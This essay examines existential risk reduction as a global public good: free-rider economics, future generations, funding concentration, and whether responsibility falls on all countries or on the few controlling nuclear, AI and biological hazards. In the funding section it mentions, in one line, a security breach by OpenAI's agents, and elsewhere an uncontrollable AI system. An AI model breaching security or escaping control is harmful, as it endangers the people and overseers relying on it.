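# Existential risk reduction as a global public good: whether every country and sector has a share in it

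## What a global public good is and why lower existential risk counts as one

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are common examples. Anyone who lowers such a risk lowers it for everyone, including people who contributed nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a global public good, and they expect the world to end up with too little of it. Whether every country and sector has a duty to help reduce the risk depends partly on what kind of public good this is.

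The usual definition of existential risk goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* classifies risks by scope (how many people a harm reaches, over how many generations) and severity. Existential risks are extreme on both measures, because the harm is crushing and falls on all or almost all future generations. Extinction is the clearest example. Bostrom also counted a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, and one that reaches advanced technology in a way so flawed that it loses most of the value it could have had.

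A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm worldwide from which humanity might still recover. To show how this differs from an existential risk, Bostrom used the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors could rebuild on a planet that will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. The war with survivors is a global catastrophe, and it becomes an existential one only if they never recover. The same hazard can therefore pose the two risks to very different degrees, and a country that prepares well for a bad pandemic may be doing little to prevent extinction. Bostrom worried that research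 money meant for existential risks would shift towards catastrophes that pose hardly any existential risk.

Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and he warned that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk at 1 in 6 over the coming century. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, took Ord's estimate as a starting point for his May 2026 Giblin Lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction*. The size of the risk affects how much reducing it is worth, but not whether reducing it is a public good.

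### Two properties

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it once it exists. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside 2009), a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, gives the classic example of a lighthouse. Its beam guides one ship without growing dimmer for the next, and the keeper cannot hide it from ships whose owners have paid nothing.

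A loaf of bread has neither property. Fish on the high seas have only one, since a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others, but any boat may fish there. Barrett pointed out in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that a licence system could in principle keep boats out of a fishery. No such system could exclude anyone from a true public good.

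The eradication of smallpox is an example of a global public good. A commentary in Resources described how both rich and poor countries gained from it. Smallpox had been killing over a million people a year, almost all in poor countries. Rich countries could stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous. No government could have excluded countries that refused to help from the benefits of eradication.

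The word "global" is less settled. The International Task Force, in definitions that the Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?* reproduces, reserved it for goods that benefit all countries "and, therefore, all persons", and called a good regional if it benefits the countries of one territory. South Africa's G20 Presidency acknowledged that no definition is universally accepted, in a paper that Brazil and Argentina declined to endorse. The Presidency described global public goods as ones that no single country can provide alone, which would rule out cases that Barrett treats as standard, such as deflecting an asteroid. Inge Kaul (2025), who has worked on the concept since the 1990s, asked for a definition free of value judgments and defined these goods as public in consumption. Her definition is safer here because it leaves open who supplies the good.

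Existential risk is a public bad, so reducing it is a public good. A plague that could reach every country threatens everyone, no one can opt out of the threat, and one person's exposure doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a laboratory makes an accidental release less likely, it makes both its neighbours and a farmer in Bolivia safer, and it can't withhold that safety from either. A well-stocked bunker is different because it protects only its occupants, who can keep others out.

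On this account, a country supplies the good by lowering the probability of extinction. Leigh modeled that probability as a function that rises with the world's stock of dangerous capability (A) and falls with its stock of defensive capacity (D). A country can therefore contribute by building defenses, such as a system for detecting new pathogens, or by choosing not to build dangerous capability. Either way, the result is hard to show to voters, since success means that nothing dramatic happens.

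Not everything people want for the world is a global public good. Barrett counted human rights as one because violations distress people far away. In *Why Cooperate?*, another review of Barrett's book, Jonathan Anomaly (2009) objected that if the distress is the harm, covering up a massacre would also be a public good, and perhaps a cheaper one. He wanted economists to distinguish what people everywhere in fact desire from what some moral theory says they should desire. Preventing extinction meets that test well because most people, even those who agree on little else, would rather not die in an engineered plague. Preventing Bostrom's flawed futures meets it less clearly. Bostrom accepted that calling a future dismally flawed is a value judgment, and where people disagree about that judgment, what some consider a public good may be a loss to others.

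### Ten countries and a bill

Suppose ten equal countries face a common danger, and a single measure against it costs 3 and is worth 1 to each of them. The world gains 10 − 3 = 7 if somebody takes the measure. But a country that pays for it alone loses 2, while the other nine gain 1 each for nothing. Each government would therefore like another to pay, and if they all wait, nobody takes the measure. Enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others is called free riding. It requires neither malice nor stupidity, because each government can be calculating its own costs and benefits correctly.

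Barrett stated the condition in general form. Rank the countries by how much they would benefit, B₁ being the largest benefit, and let C be the cost of the good. If B₁ is greater than C, the good will probably appear, since at least one country would gain by paying for it all. The trouble starts when

B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ > C > B₁,

so that the world would gain but no country would gain by acting alone. In the example, 10 > 3 > 1.

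Barrett expected countries to supply a good of this kind if they could coordinate their payments, and the arithmetic supports this. If all ten countries split the cost, each pays 0.3 and ends up 0.7 ahead. Even four countries could fund it at 0.75 each, with the other six riding free. If one of the four then quit, the remaining three would have to pay 1 each for a benefit of 1, so they would have no reason to continue. The country that quit would save 0.75 but probably lose its own benefit of 1, which gives it a reason to stay.

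Cooperation is harder when safety depends on many separate measures. Suppose each of the ten countries can take a measure of its own, which again costs 3 and is worth 1 to every country. If all ten act, each receives 10 and spends 3, for a net gain of 7. If one holds back while the others act, it receives 9 and spends nothing. Holding back leaves a country 2 better off whatever the others do, but if all ten hold back, each ends with 0 instead of 7. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and coordination is not enough to solve it because every party to an agreement has a standing reason to break it. Barrett regarded enforcement as the greatest challenge in such cases.

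A state can tax its residents to fund lighthouses and armies, whether or not they would have contributed voluntarily, and prosecute those who evade the tax. A world government could likewise charge each of the ten countries 0.3 and buy the measure, but no institution has that power over states. The United Nations cannot levy a tax, and a treaty binds only the governments that choose to join it.

### People who cannot pay

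Bostrom argued that even a world government would do too little to reduce existential risk. He called this good "pan-generational" because its benefits extend to all the generations that would otherwise never exist. As with other global public goods, a single nation captures only a small part of the value of the safety it produces. But with existential risk, he wrote, "even a world state may capture only a small fraction of the benefits", namely those that go to people now alive. Future people would gladly pay the present generation enormous sums for a little more care, but they have no way to do so. Leigh noted that they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or compensate anyone for protecting them.

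Now suppose the measure in the ten-country example is worth 1 to each country's living population, 10 in all, and another 90 to people not yet born, for a total benefit of 100. The table shows the net gain at three prices, depending on whose benefit the decision-maker counts.

| Cost of the measure | One country paying alone (benefit 1) | World government serving only the living (benefit 10) | Living and future people together (benefit 100) |
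|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +9.5 | +99.5 |
| 3 | −2 | +7 | +97 |
| 30 | −29 | −20 | +70 |

If the measure costs 3, the only obstacle is that countries decide separately, and a world government would remove it. If it costs 30, a world government that faithfully served its living citizens would still turn it down, even though the measure is worth more than three times its cost counting the benefits to future generations.

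If anything, 90 is a low figure. In his most cautious estimate, Bostrom assumed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives of normal length, or more than a million for every person alive today.

How much of this argument holds depends on whether future lives count, and philosophers disagree about that. On what Parfit called the total view, a worthwhile life adds value whenever it occurs. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never come into existence are not worse off for it. The 90 then becomes zero, and existential safety is a global public good like many others, which a competent world government would supply in sufficient quantity. Discounting also shrinks the future benefit. If that benefit is a century away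 on average, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year reduces 90 to a little under 5, and the measure costing 30 is no longer worth buying. Leigh noted that much of economics uses rates of 3 to 5 per cent, but thought them a poor fit for human survival, since at 5 per cent the life of Christopher Columbus outweighs those of all 8 billion people alive today.

The gap also narrows the more living people care about their descendants. If they valued each future benefit at a tenth of their own, the world government in the example would pay up to 19 instead of 10, still well short of 100.

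Other public goods also benefit future generations. Nobody will need a smallpox vaccination in 2100, and Barrett counted the savings from eradication as continuing indefinitely. But the countries that paid for eradication recovered their money many times over within their own citizens' lifetimes. Bostrom claims that with existential risk, on the total view, nearly all the benefit lies beyond the lifetimes of the people who have to pay. A good can also change from private to public over time. A refuge whose occupants would rebuild civilisation is a private good for the people with access to it, but a public good for all their descendants.

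### How contributions combine

In the example with ten separate measures, the efforts added up, but often they do not. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what each person provides, and he described two other rules. Todd Sandler has done much to develop the idea since. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, a survey of the field, listed the "aggregator technology", the rule by which contributions combine, among the four properties that affect a global public good's prospects. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), arranged his chapters largely by these rules, and the names below mostly follow his. Suppose three countries contribute 5, 2 and 1.

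With a **single best effort** good, the most capable contributor supplies all of it, so the level equals the largest contribution, which is 5 here. Hirshleifer called this "best shot". The usual example is deflecting an asteroid.

Under **aggregate effort**, the level of the good is the sum of all contributions, here 8. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions works this way, because the atmosphere mixes the gases wherever they come from.

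For a **weakest-link** good, whoever does least sets the level, so it is 1. Disease eradication is an example, because a disease is not eradicated while any country still has it.

**Mutual restraint.** The good exists when actors refrain from something dangerous, such as using nuclear weapons.

Hirshleifer found that, compared with the ordinary sum, the weakest-link rule makes undersupply considerably milder and the best-shot rule makes it worse. The weakest-link rule helps because the country giving 1 cannot free-ride on the others when its own low contribution limits what it receives. Under the best-shot rule, the country giving 2 adds nothing, and every country has reason to hope that another will make the big effort.

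The *Resources* commentary held that one country would find it worthwhile to deflect a doomsday asteroid by itself. When the benefit to a single capable country exceeds the whole cost (Barrett's B₁ > C), that country has good reason to act even if nobody helps. This is compatible with Anomaly's reservation that several capable countries may each try to leave the cost to another, so that such goods still tend to be undersupplied. Under the weakest-link rule, the country doing least may be willing to do more but unable to, a problem that Hirshleifer's comparison leaves out. Barrett noted that some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate smallpox on their own.

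Mutual restraint, which is absent from Hirshleifer's list, describes what countries do, while the other categories describe how countries' contributions combine. A single case can therefore fall under more than one category. In his 2006 chapter, Barrett used the protection of the ozone layer as an example both of adding up contributions and of countries gaining by restraint. Restraint can also depend on the weakest link. Bostrom warned that if states agreed to give up a dangerous line of research, a single defector could cancel the benefit for all. Who has to act on an existential hazard depends heavily on its category, and most hazards do not fit neatly into one.

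### Where the idea came from

The economist Paul Samuelson laid out the modern theory of public goods in 1954. On his account, a society has the right amount of a public good when the benefits of one more unit, added up over everyone who enjoys it, equal that unit's cost. Someone who counts only their own benefit would stop paying for more much earlier. In 1965, Mancur Olson argued that small groups supply themselves with shared goods more easily than large ones. Barrett later offered a reason why this should hold among states. Countries can punish a free rider by cutting their own contributions, but this hurts them too. The more countries contribute, the more they stand to lose by cutting back and the less credible the threat is, which is discouraging in a world of nearly 200 states.

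Kaul and two co-editors collected work on global public goods in a 1999 volume. Bostrom, who had defined existential risk in 2002, cited Kaul's work when he applied the term to it in 2013. He added that the main beneficiaries of reducing the risk are future generations, who have no representation in any parliament and would have none even in one elected by the whole world. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, presented the simpler half of the argument to policymakers, that reducing the risk of disaster is a global public good and individual nations will therefore tend to underinvest in it.

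According to Leigh, Ord argued in his 2020 book that existential risk combines the difficulties of global coordination with those of making policy across generations. In 2026, Leigh treated these as two separate forces and added others, including one familiar from the economics of innovation. A firm or state that builds a more powerful technology keeps much of the profit or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of building a safeguard goes to rivals and to people who have not been born.

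## The view that every country and sector has a share

The broadest answer to the question of who should reduce existential risk is that everyone should. Most versions of this view rest on an argument with four steps:

1. Everyone benefits when existential risk falls.
2. Many countries and professions each hold some of the means of reducing it.
3. No single community holds enough of those means to do the job alone.
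4. So every country and every sector should do part of the work.

Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues came closest to stating this view in full in *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a briefing note for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. They called for governance at both national and international levels because "no single institution possesses the legitimacy to act independently on a global scale". They wanted governments and companies to work together because many of the worst hazards originate in technology, and they wanted many sectors to take part because harm would spread from one to the next.

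Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a University of Cambridge review, held that reducing many of these risks "will require a global response". They prepared the review to inform the UN note, which they co-wrote with five others, so the two documents are closer to one source than two. In Australia, Tom Barber (2024), in the Lowy Institute's *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge*, discussed climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and wrote that "collective action will be imperative".

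Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar position by another route. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. They therefore favour a broad set of defences, with alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as only one part, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) also proposes making resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, the central goal of AI policy. These claims are about managing AI, and a reader could accept them without believing that every country owes something towards preventing extinction.

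### Benefit, capability and duty

The word "share" can mean three things. A country has a share in the benefit if it becomes safer when the risk falls, in the capability if it can help lower the risk, and in the duty if it ought to do so. Supporters of the view often move from benefit to duty without noticing that the first doesn't imply the second.

If NASA deflected an asteroid that would have killed everyone, people in Malawi would gain as much as people in Texas. But Malawi has no rocket that could reach an asteroid, so it can't have a duty to launch one. Dividing responsibility by benefit also ignores who created the danger. When a chemical plant leaks into a river, the households downstream gain most from the repair, yet few people think those households should pay for it.

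A country may be able to help and still have no duty to, perhaps because a neighbour caused the problem and could fix it for a tenth of the price. Supporters of the argument therefore need a moral principle to get from its first three steps to the fourth. One candidate is that anyone who can help prevent an enormous harm with little sacrifice should do so. Another is that people who gain from a joint effort should share the burden.

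The international relations scholar Toni Erskine (2022) argued that individual states have limited capacity to deal with threats such as nuclear war and climate change, so they share a responsibility that they can meet only by deliberating and coordinating with one another. On this account, a country that could achieve nothing alone might still have a duty to take part.

### How few people do the work

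The second and third steps of the argument are factual claims, and current staffing gives some evidence about them. In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. This estimate comes largely from the staff pages of about 120 organisations and probably misses many people. Even twice that number would be tiny compared with the 690,900 full-time green jobs in the United Kingdom alone in 2023.

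Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that, judging from how AI companies staff their teams, the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. But the field is growing fast. The people running its research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, more than the field's entire workforce as counted a year earlier, although not all of them will find jobs in the field.

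Many more people work on pandemics and nuclear weapons, but Sundaram and Mani found it unclear whether the governance of either covers globally catastrophic scenarios, let alone existential ones.

The money comes from even fewer sources. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy. The table gives the commitments, in millions of dollars, that it reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

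| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | 168 | 351 | on track for over 1,000 |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 in part of the year |

In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety and security, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Two other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted about $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Longview, which advises donors and runs a pooled fund, reported a 2025 total of over $50 million in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Together with Coefficient Giving's $416 million for AI and biosecurity, this comes to about $500 million, of which Coefficient Giving provided more than four-fifths. Its share of all spending is lower, because this total omits governments, other donors and the safety teams that AI companies fund themselves.

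Coefficient Giving in turn relies on Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Over $200 million of that came from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That leaves roughly four-fifths from Good Ventures. If its AI and biosecurity grants drew on the same mix of donors, the couple paid for about two-thirds of what the three funders gave. The dependence is easing, since the amount from other donors more than doubled that year.

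### What a narrow base costs

When one foundation supports most of a field, organisations that have done nothing wrong can close because its two funders change their minds. The fortune of those funders, Tuna and Moskovitz, is also tied to the AI industry, which much of the field studies. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that they held a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $500 million. They moved it into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest.

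New donations may strengthen the connection. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) wrote that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. She estimated the next wave of donations at $40 billion a year and said it depended on two stock market listings.

Anthropic listed in November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, as WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported. The money will take time to arrive, since many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of it may go to global health or animal welfare. The part that goes to AI safety will rise and fall with the price of AI shares, so the organisations that check on AI companies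 could lose income whenever those companies do badly. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the listings to shift the centre of philanthropy to Silicon Valley. That would increase the number of donors but do little to widen the range of places they come from.

A small community can also overlook hazards. About 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants went to AI, 7 per cent to biology and 7 per cent to everything else. Longview helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive philanthropy on nuclear weapons, but Coefficient Giving's AI programme committed that much about every ten days in 2025. One argument for this emphasis is that Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century at 1 in 10, which is 60 per cent of his estimate of the total risk.

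Volcanoes may be one of the neglected hazards. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an eruption this century at 1 in 10,000. Sundaram and Mani contrasted this with an estimate, co-authored by Mani, that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption is as high as 1 in 6, and they warned that low figures like Ord's draw money away from preparation. The two estimates measure different things, because civilisation could survive an eruption that threatened it. More importantly, a moderate eruption could do global damage if it struck near a cluster of shipping lanes and undersea cables, and a volcanologist is more likely to think of that than a philosopher or a machine learning researcher.

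Other communities also overlook some risks. Stauffer and colleagues started from a list of 302 hazards that UN and scientific bodies had drawn up for disaster planners. They asked experts which could escalate into a global catastrophe and used 254 responses to settle on ten. These included pandemics and nuclear winter, but also harmful algal blooms, which specialists in existential risk seldom discuss. The original list contained no hazards from AI, so the team had to add AI separately, along with climate change. The survey supports the third step of the argument, since neither the specialists nor the UN and scientific bodies had a complete list. It doesn't show that the specialists had their priorities wrong, because it's hard to see how algal blooms would end humanity.

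Another argument for this view concerns legitimacy. Sundaram and Mani searched the academic database Scopus and found 455 documents on existential risk and 131 on global catastrophic risk up to 2024. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed to 64.8 per cent of the literature, authors in South America to 3.4 per cent and authors in Africa to 1.1 per cent. Sundaram and Mani wrote that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, although their own appendix lists centres at Kyoto and Peking universities. The search covered only work in English, so it probably overstates the imbalance.

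The people who fund, study and report on the subject also overlap. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* traced the links between Anthropic's staff and effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where the money does the most good, and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is the outlet's primary funder. This overlap doesn't make the community's conclusions false, but a government in Nairobi or Jakarta has less reason to accept restrictions on its laboratories if nobody from its region helped to write them.

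### What each sector could do

Health services can report unusual outbreaks early. The legally binding International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization of an event that may become an international emergency. A government can report only what its clinics and laboratories have detected, so a well-run hospital in a poor district may do more for the rest of the world than one would expect from its budget.

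In **agriculture**, farmers and vets can watch for diseases that might pass from animals to people. They would also be among the first to see an attack on food. A UN framework for responding to the deliberate use of disease therefore involves the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health alongside the health and security agencies. Farmers can also grow food for countries that have lost their harvests, and distant countries may be best placed to do this.

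Insurers can price house fires accurately because fires are common. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh put a house's annual chance of fire at about 1 in 300. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics, so insurers can't price them the same way. An insurer could still refuse to cover a laboratory that skips basic precautions, which would give the laboratory a reason to take them even if the premium were partly guesswork. Banks and finance ministries could help pay for preparedness in poorer countries. The pandemic agreement that WHO negotiators finalised in April 2025 included a coordinating financial mechanism.

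The **armed forces** of nuclear states run the command systems that would carry a launch order, and can make an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely. A handful of governments are therefore especially accountable for nuclear risk, as the leading developers are for risk from AI. Other countries can contribute by not acquiring nuclear weapons. Regional treaties ban these weapons across Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia, and nuclear-weapon-free zones cover the whole southern hemisphere.

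One of the clearest tasks for **technology firms** is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Leigh cited a project in which researchers rebuilt horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered. The project cost about $100,000 and took roughly six months. A supplier that checks orders against known dangerous sequences makes it harder for someone to do the same with smallpox, but only if its competitors check too.

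**Universities** can review dangerous research before it starts. In 2011, two research groups independently created strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily among mammals than the natural virus. The debate over whether they should have done so came after the strains existed. An ethics board with some knowledge of biosecurity could have raised the question earlier. Stauffer and colleagues used the case to show how governance lags behind technology.

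**Local governments** can test wastewater for new pathogens, and they run or oversee many of the services needed in a crisis. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post about a paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, gave two examples that fall outside an AI company's job. A city would need to be able to restart its own electricity from a complete shutdown after an AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid, and officials would need to be willing to rerun an election after a deepfake had deceived much of the electorate.

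The second step of the argument, that many professions can do something useful, therefore looks sound. But much of what they can do would detect or contain a catastrophe only after it had begun. This helps most with hazards that unfold over weeks or months, where a quick response can keep a disaster from becoming irreversible. Leigh acknowledged that late action is much less likely to save anyone if extinction comes abruptly or cascades too quickly for institutions to respond. For example, being able to restart its power grid makes a city better prepared for a cyberattack but does little about an AI system that no one can control.

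### National risk assessments

Before a government can assign any of these tasks, some part of it has to take the risk seriously. National risk assessments are the obvious place to start, but Stauffer and colleagues found that they prioritise the most likely and frequent events. A catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing 5 billion people would cause 500,000 deaths a year on average, 500 times as many as a flood that kills 1,000 people every year. Yet the catastrophe would come near the bottom of a list that ranked hazards by likelihood.

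The United States has gone further than most. Its intelligence agencies warned the incoming Biden administration in their *Global Trends* report that technological advances may increase the number of existential threats. In 2022 the country passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. According to Sundaram and Mani, the Act requires assessment of risks that could cause "significant harm to human civilization" and requires disaster planners to take them into account. Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies, although Sundaram and Mani could not tell how legislators had chosen them.

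Australia's progress has been more tentative. The Strategist's *Putting global catastrophic risk on the Australian intelligence community’s radar* cited the American warning and urged a review of Australia's intelligence agencies to give the subject special attention. Leigh's 2026 lecture was an unusual step for a serving minister, but it doesn't commit the government to any action.

Assessment doesn't guarantee preparation, as the record on pandemics shows. The International Health Regulations call for national preparedness plans, and the World Health Organization coordinates voluntary evaluations of them, but nobody enforces the results. When COVID-19 arrived, many countries had applied the regulations only in part, and some deliberately ignored them.

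*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay on the AI as Normal Technology website, gives two reasons for similar reluctance over AI in the United States. Resilience takes a lot of ordinary policymaking, which a rigid federal government does badly, and politicians find it easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society as a whole.

### Whose job it is

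An old complaint about shared work is that when everyone is responsible for a job, no one does it. Supporters of the view have supplied some of the evidence for this complaint. Stauffer and colleagues listed "shared responsibility" among ten challenges for governing these hazards, because unclear roles hinder coordinated planning. They gave the example of Europe in 2015 and 2016, when more than a million displaced people arrived and countries adopted separate policies that often shifted the burden onto their neighbours. Sundaram and Mani thought it almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible in a global catastrophe, because no such event has yet tested the arrangements.

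The best reply is to assign each share to someone as a specific task. A pledge that "Australia will help to prevent pandemics" gives no one a task, so the government could instead pledge that "the health department will test wastewater at every international airport by June and send the results to a named office". Anyone could then check in July whether the department had done it. Stauffer and colleagues similarly wanted the centre of government to take charge of these risks instead of adding them to the load of disaster agencies.

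Different countries can also take different tasks. Leigh argued that a country of Australia's size would have more influence by excelling in a narrow field, such as biosecurity or the evaluation of AI systems, than by attempting everything. He pointed to the international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members include Kenya and Singapore as well as the United States and the European Union. Specialisation answers part of the objection, but someone has to check countries' choices for gaps, such as several countries working on AI evaluation and none on biosecurity.

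Asteroid defence shows that the approach can work. After recommendations at the UN in 2013, two bodies divided the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network tracks dangerous objects, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group works out what space agencies could do about them. American agencies rehearse their response in regular exercises, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed an asteroid's course. When astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a more than 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, the warning network shared information with governments and organised further observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025.

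Asteroids are an easy case, however, because nobody profits from them and only a few space agencies could deflect one. A government that restrains its own biotechnology or AI industry gives up income and perhaps military advantage, and assigning it a clear responsibility does not make up for that loss.

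## The view that responsibility lies with the few who control the hazards

Only nine governments can order a nuclear war, and the next record-breaking AI model will almost certainly come from one of a few companies. Some people therefore doubt that every country and profession shares the duty to reduce these risks. They think it falls mainly on those who control the hazards, and that others can do little except prepare for the consequences.

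The case rests on leverage, meaning how much the risk would change if one actor behaved differently. Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The company can remove all of that risk by not releasing the model, while 190 governments that spent ten years building defences good enough to stop half of such catastrophes would remove only half of it. Those defences might also work against other dangers, but people worried about this model would start with the company.

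General appeals can hide the difference between states that control a hazard and states that don't. If a resolution calls on "all states" to reduce the risk of nuclear war, Russia and Uruguay receive the same instruction, and if nothing changes, Russia's failure is no more visible than Uruguay's. A demand that Russia and the United States take their missiles off high alert names two governments and a specific action that they either take or don't. Giving every country a specific task would help, but it would still list missile commanders alongside wastewater laboratories, which don't control a hazard.

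Many supporters of this view also believe that whoever creates a risk should pay for it, but the argument from leverage doesn't depend on that principle. A government that inherited its missiles from a previous regime is still the only one that can stand them down.

### How few hands there are

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a hazard controlled by a few states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States held around 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of these were Russian or American, and France and Britain had a smaller number. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World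 nuclear forces*, estimated that the stockpiled total had grown by roughly 130 in a year.

A country's share of the warheads is only a rough guide to its share of the risk. China has about 620 warheads and North Korea perhaps 60. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. An agreement between Moscow and Washington would cover most of the world's warheads but not the conflict between India and Pakistan, so all nine nuclear-armed governments matter, not just those two.

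The most capable AI models come from fewer places still. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top spot on an index that combines many benchmarks, with Google close behind. All three companies are American. The newsletter Interconnects AI counted four substantive providers of closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) private. By a looser count, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

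Laboratories are more widely spread. Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4) laboratories, which have the strictest containment, handle pathogens such as Ebola. Koblentz (2023), in testimony to the US Congress, counted 69 of them operating, planned or under construction in 27 countries, up from 59 in 23 countries two years earlier. Europe had 26. Most of the new construction was in Asia, and King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) noted that India alone had announced plans for four. About three-quarters of the operating laboratories were in cities.

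Level 3 laboratories also handle pathogens that can cause serious disease when inhaled. The review *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 3,515 such laboratories in 149 countries, with 47.1 per cent of the laboratories in the United States. The count may be incomplete because there is no comprehensive international registry. This longer list matters because the 2011 bird flu experiments took place in enhanced Level 3 laboratories. Holding those who control dangerous biology responsible would therefore mean dealing with most of the world's governments.

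### Accountability and broad cooperation

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) tried to combine this view with the broader view that every country and sector shares responsibility, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The sixteen authors work at institutions that include Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They accepted that AI safety needs wide cooperation, but insisted that cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have far more power than anyone else to make development safe.

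They argued that as long as people describe AI safety as the job of the leading developers and states, there is a clear moral argument for those actors to do something. Calling it a global public good, they wrote, "potentially risks diluting this focused accountability". They did not show that this had happened anywhere, and their own list of open questions includes how far talk of global public goods has ever driven collective action. The idea is plausible but would be hard to test.

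Climate policy offers some support for this view. Blomquist and colleagues cited critics who argue that powerful countries have used treaties to impose uniform responsibility for a problem to which countries contributed unequally. Climate negotiators responded to this complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties, but their kind and size differ. The same principle could apply to AI, with the heaviest duties falling on the United States, China and the companies based there.

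One proposal is to build upwards from national rules, so that each level of government keeps a clear responsibility. Nuclear safety developed this way. The accident at Three Mile Island led to domestic improvements in the United States before it contributed to international standards. Starting at home also lets governments use existing regulators. The weakness is regulatory flight, in which developers move to a country with lighter rules, which a purely national approach cannot prevent.

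They also wanted the remedy to match the problem. Negotiating a treaty wastes time if one company can carry out a safety measure by itself, and so does pressing companies one by one if the measure needs international coordination. A developer can test whether its own model helps people make biological weapons, for example, but it can't stop a rival from skipping the test. Holding the few accountable is therefore not enough, even where only they control the hazard, because each can use the others' conduct as an excuse. Rivals may also refuse to share safety research that would make a competitor's models more capable.

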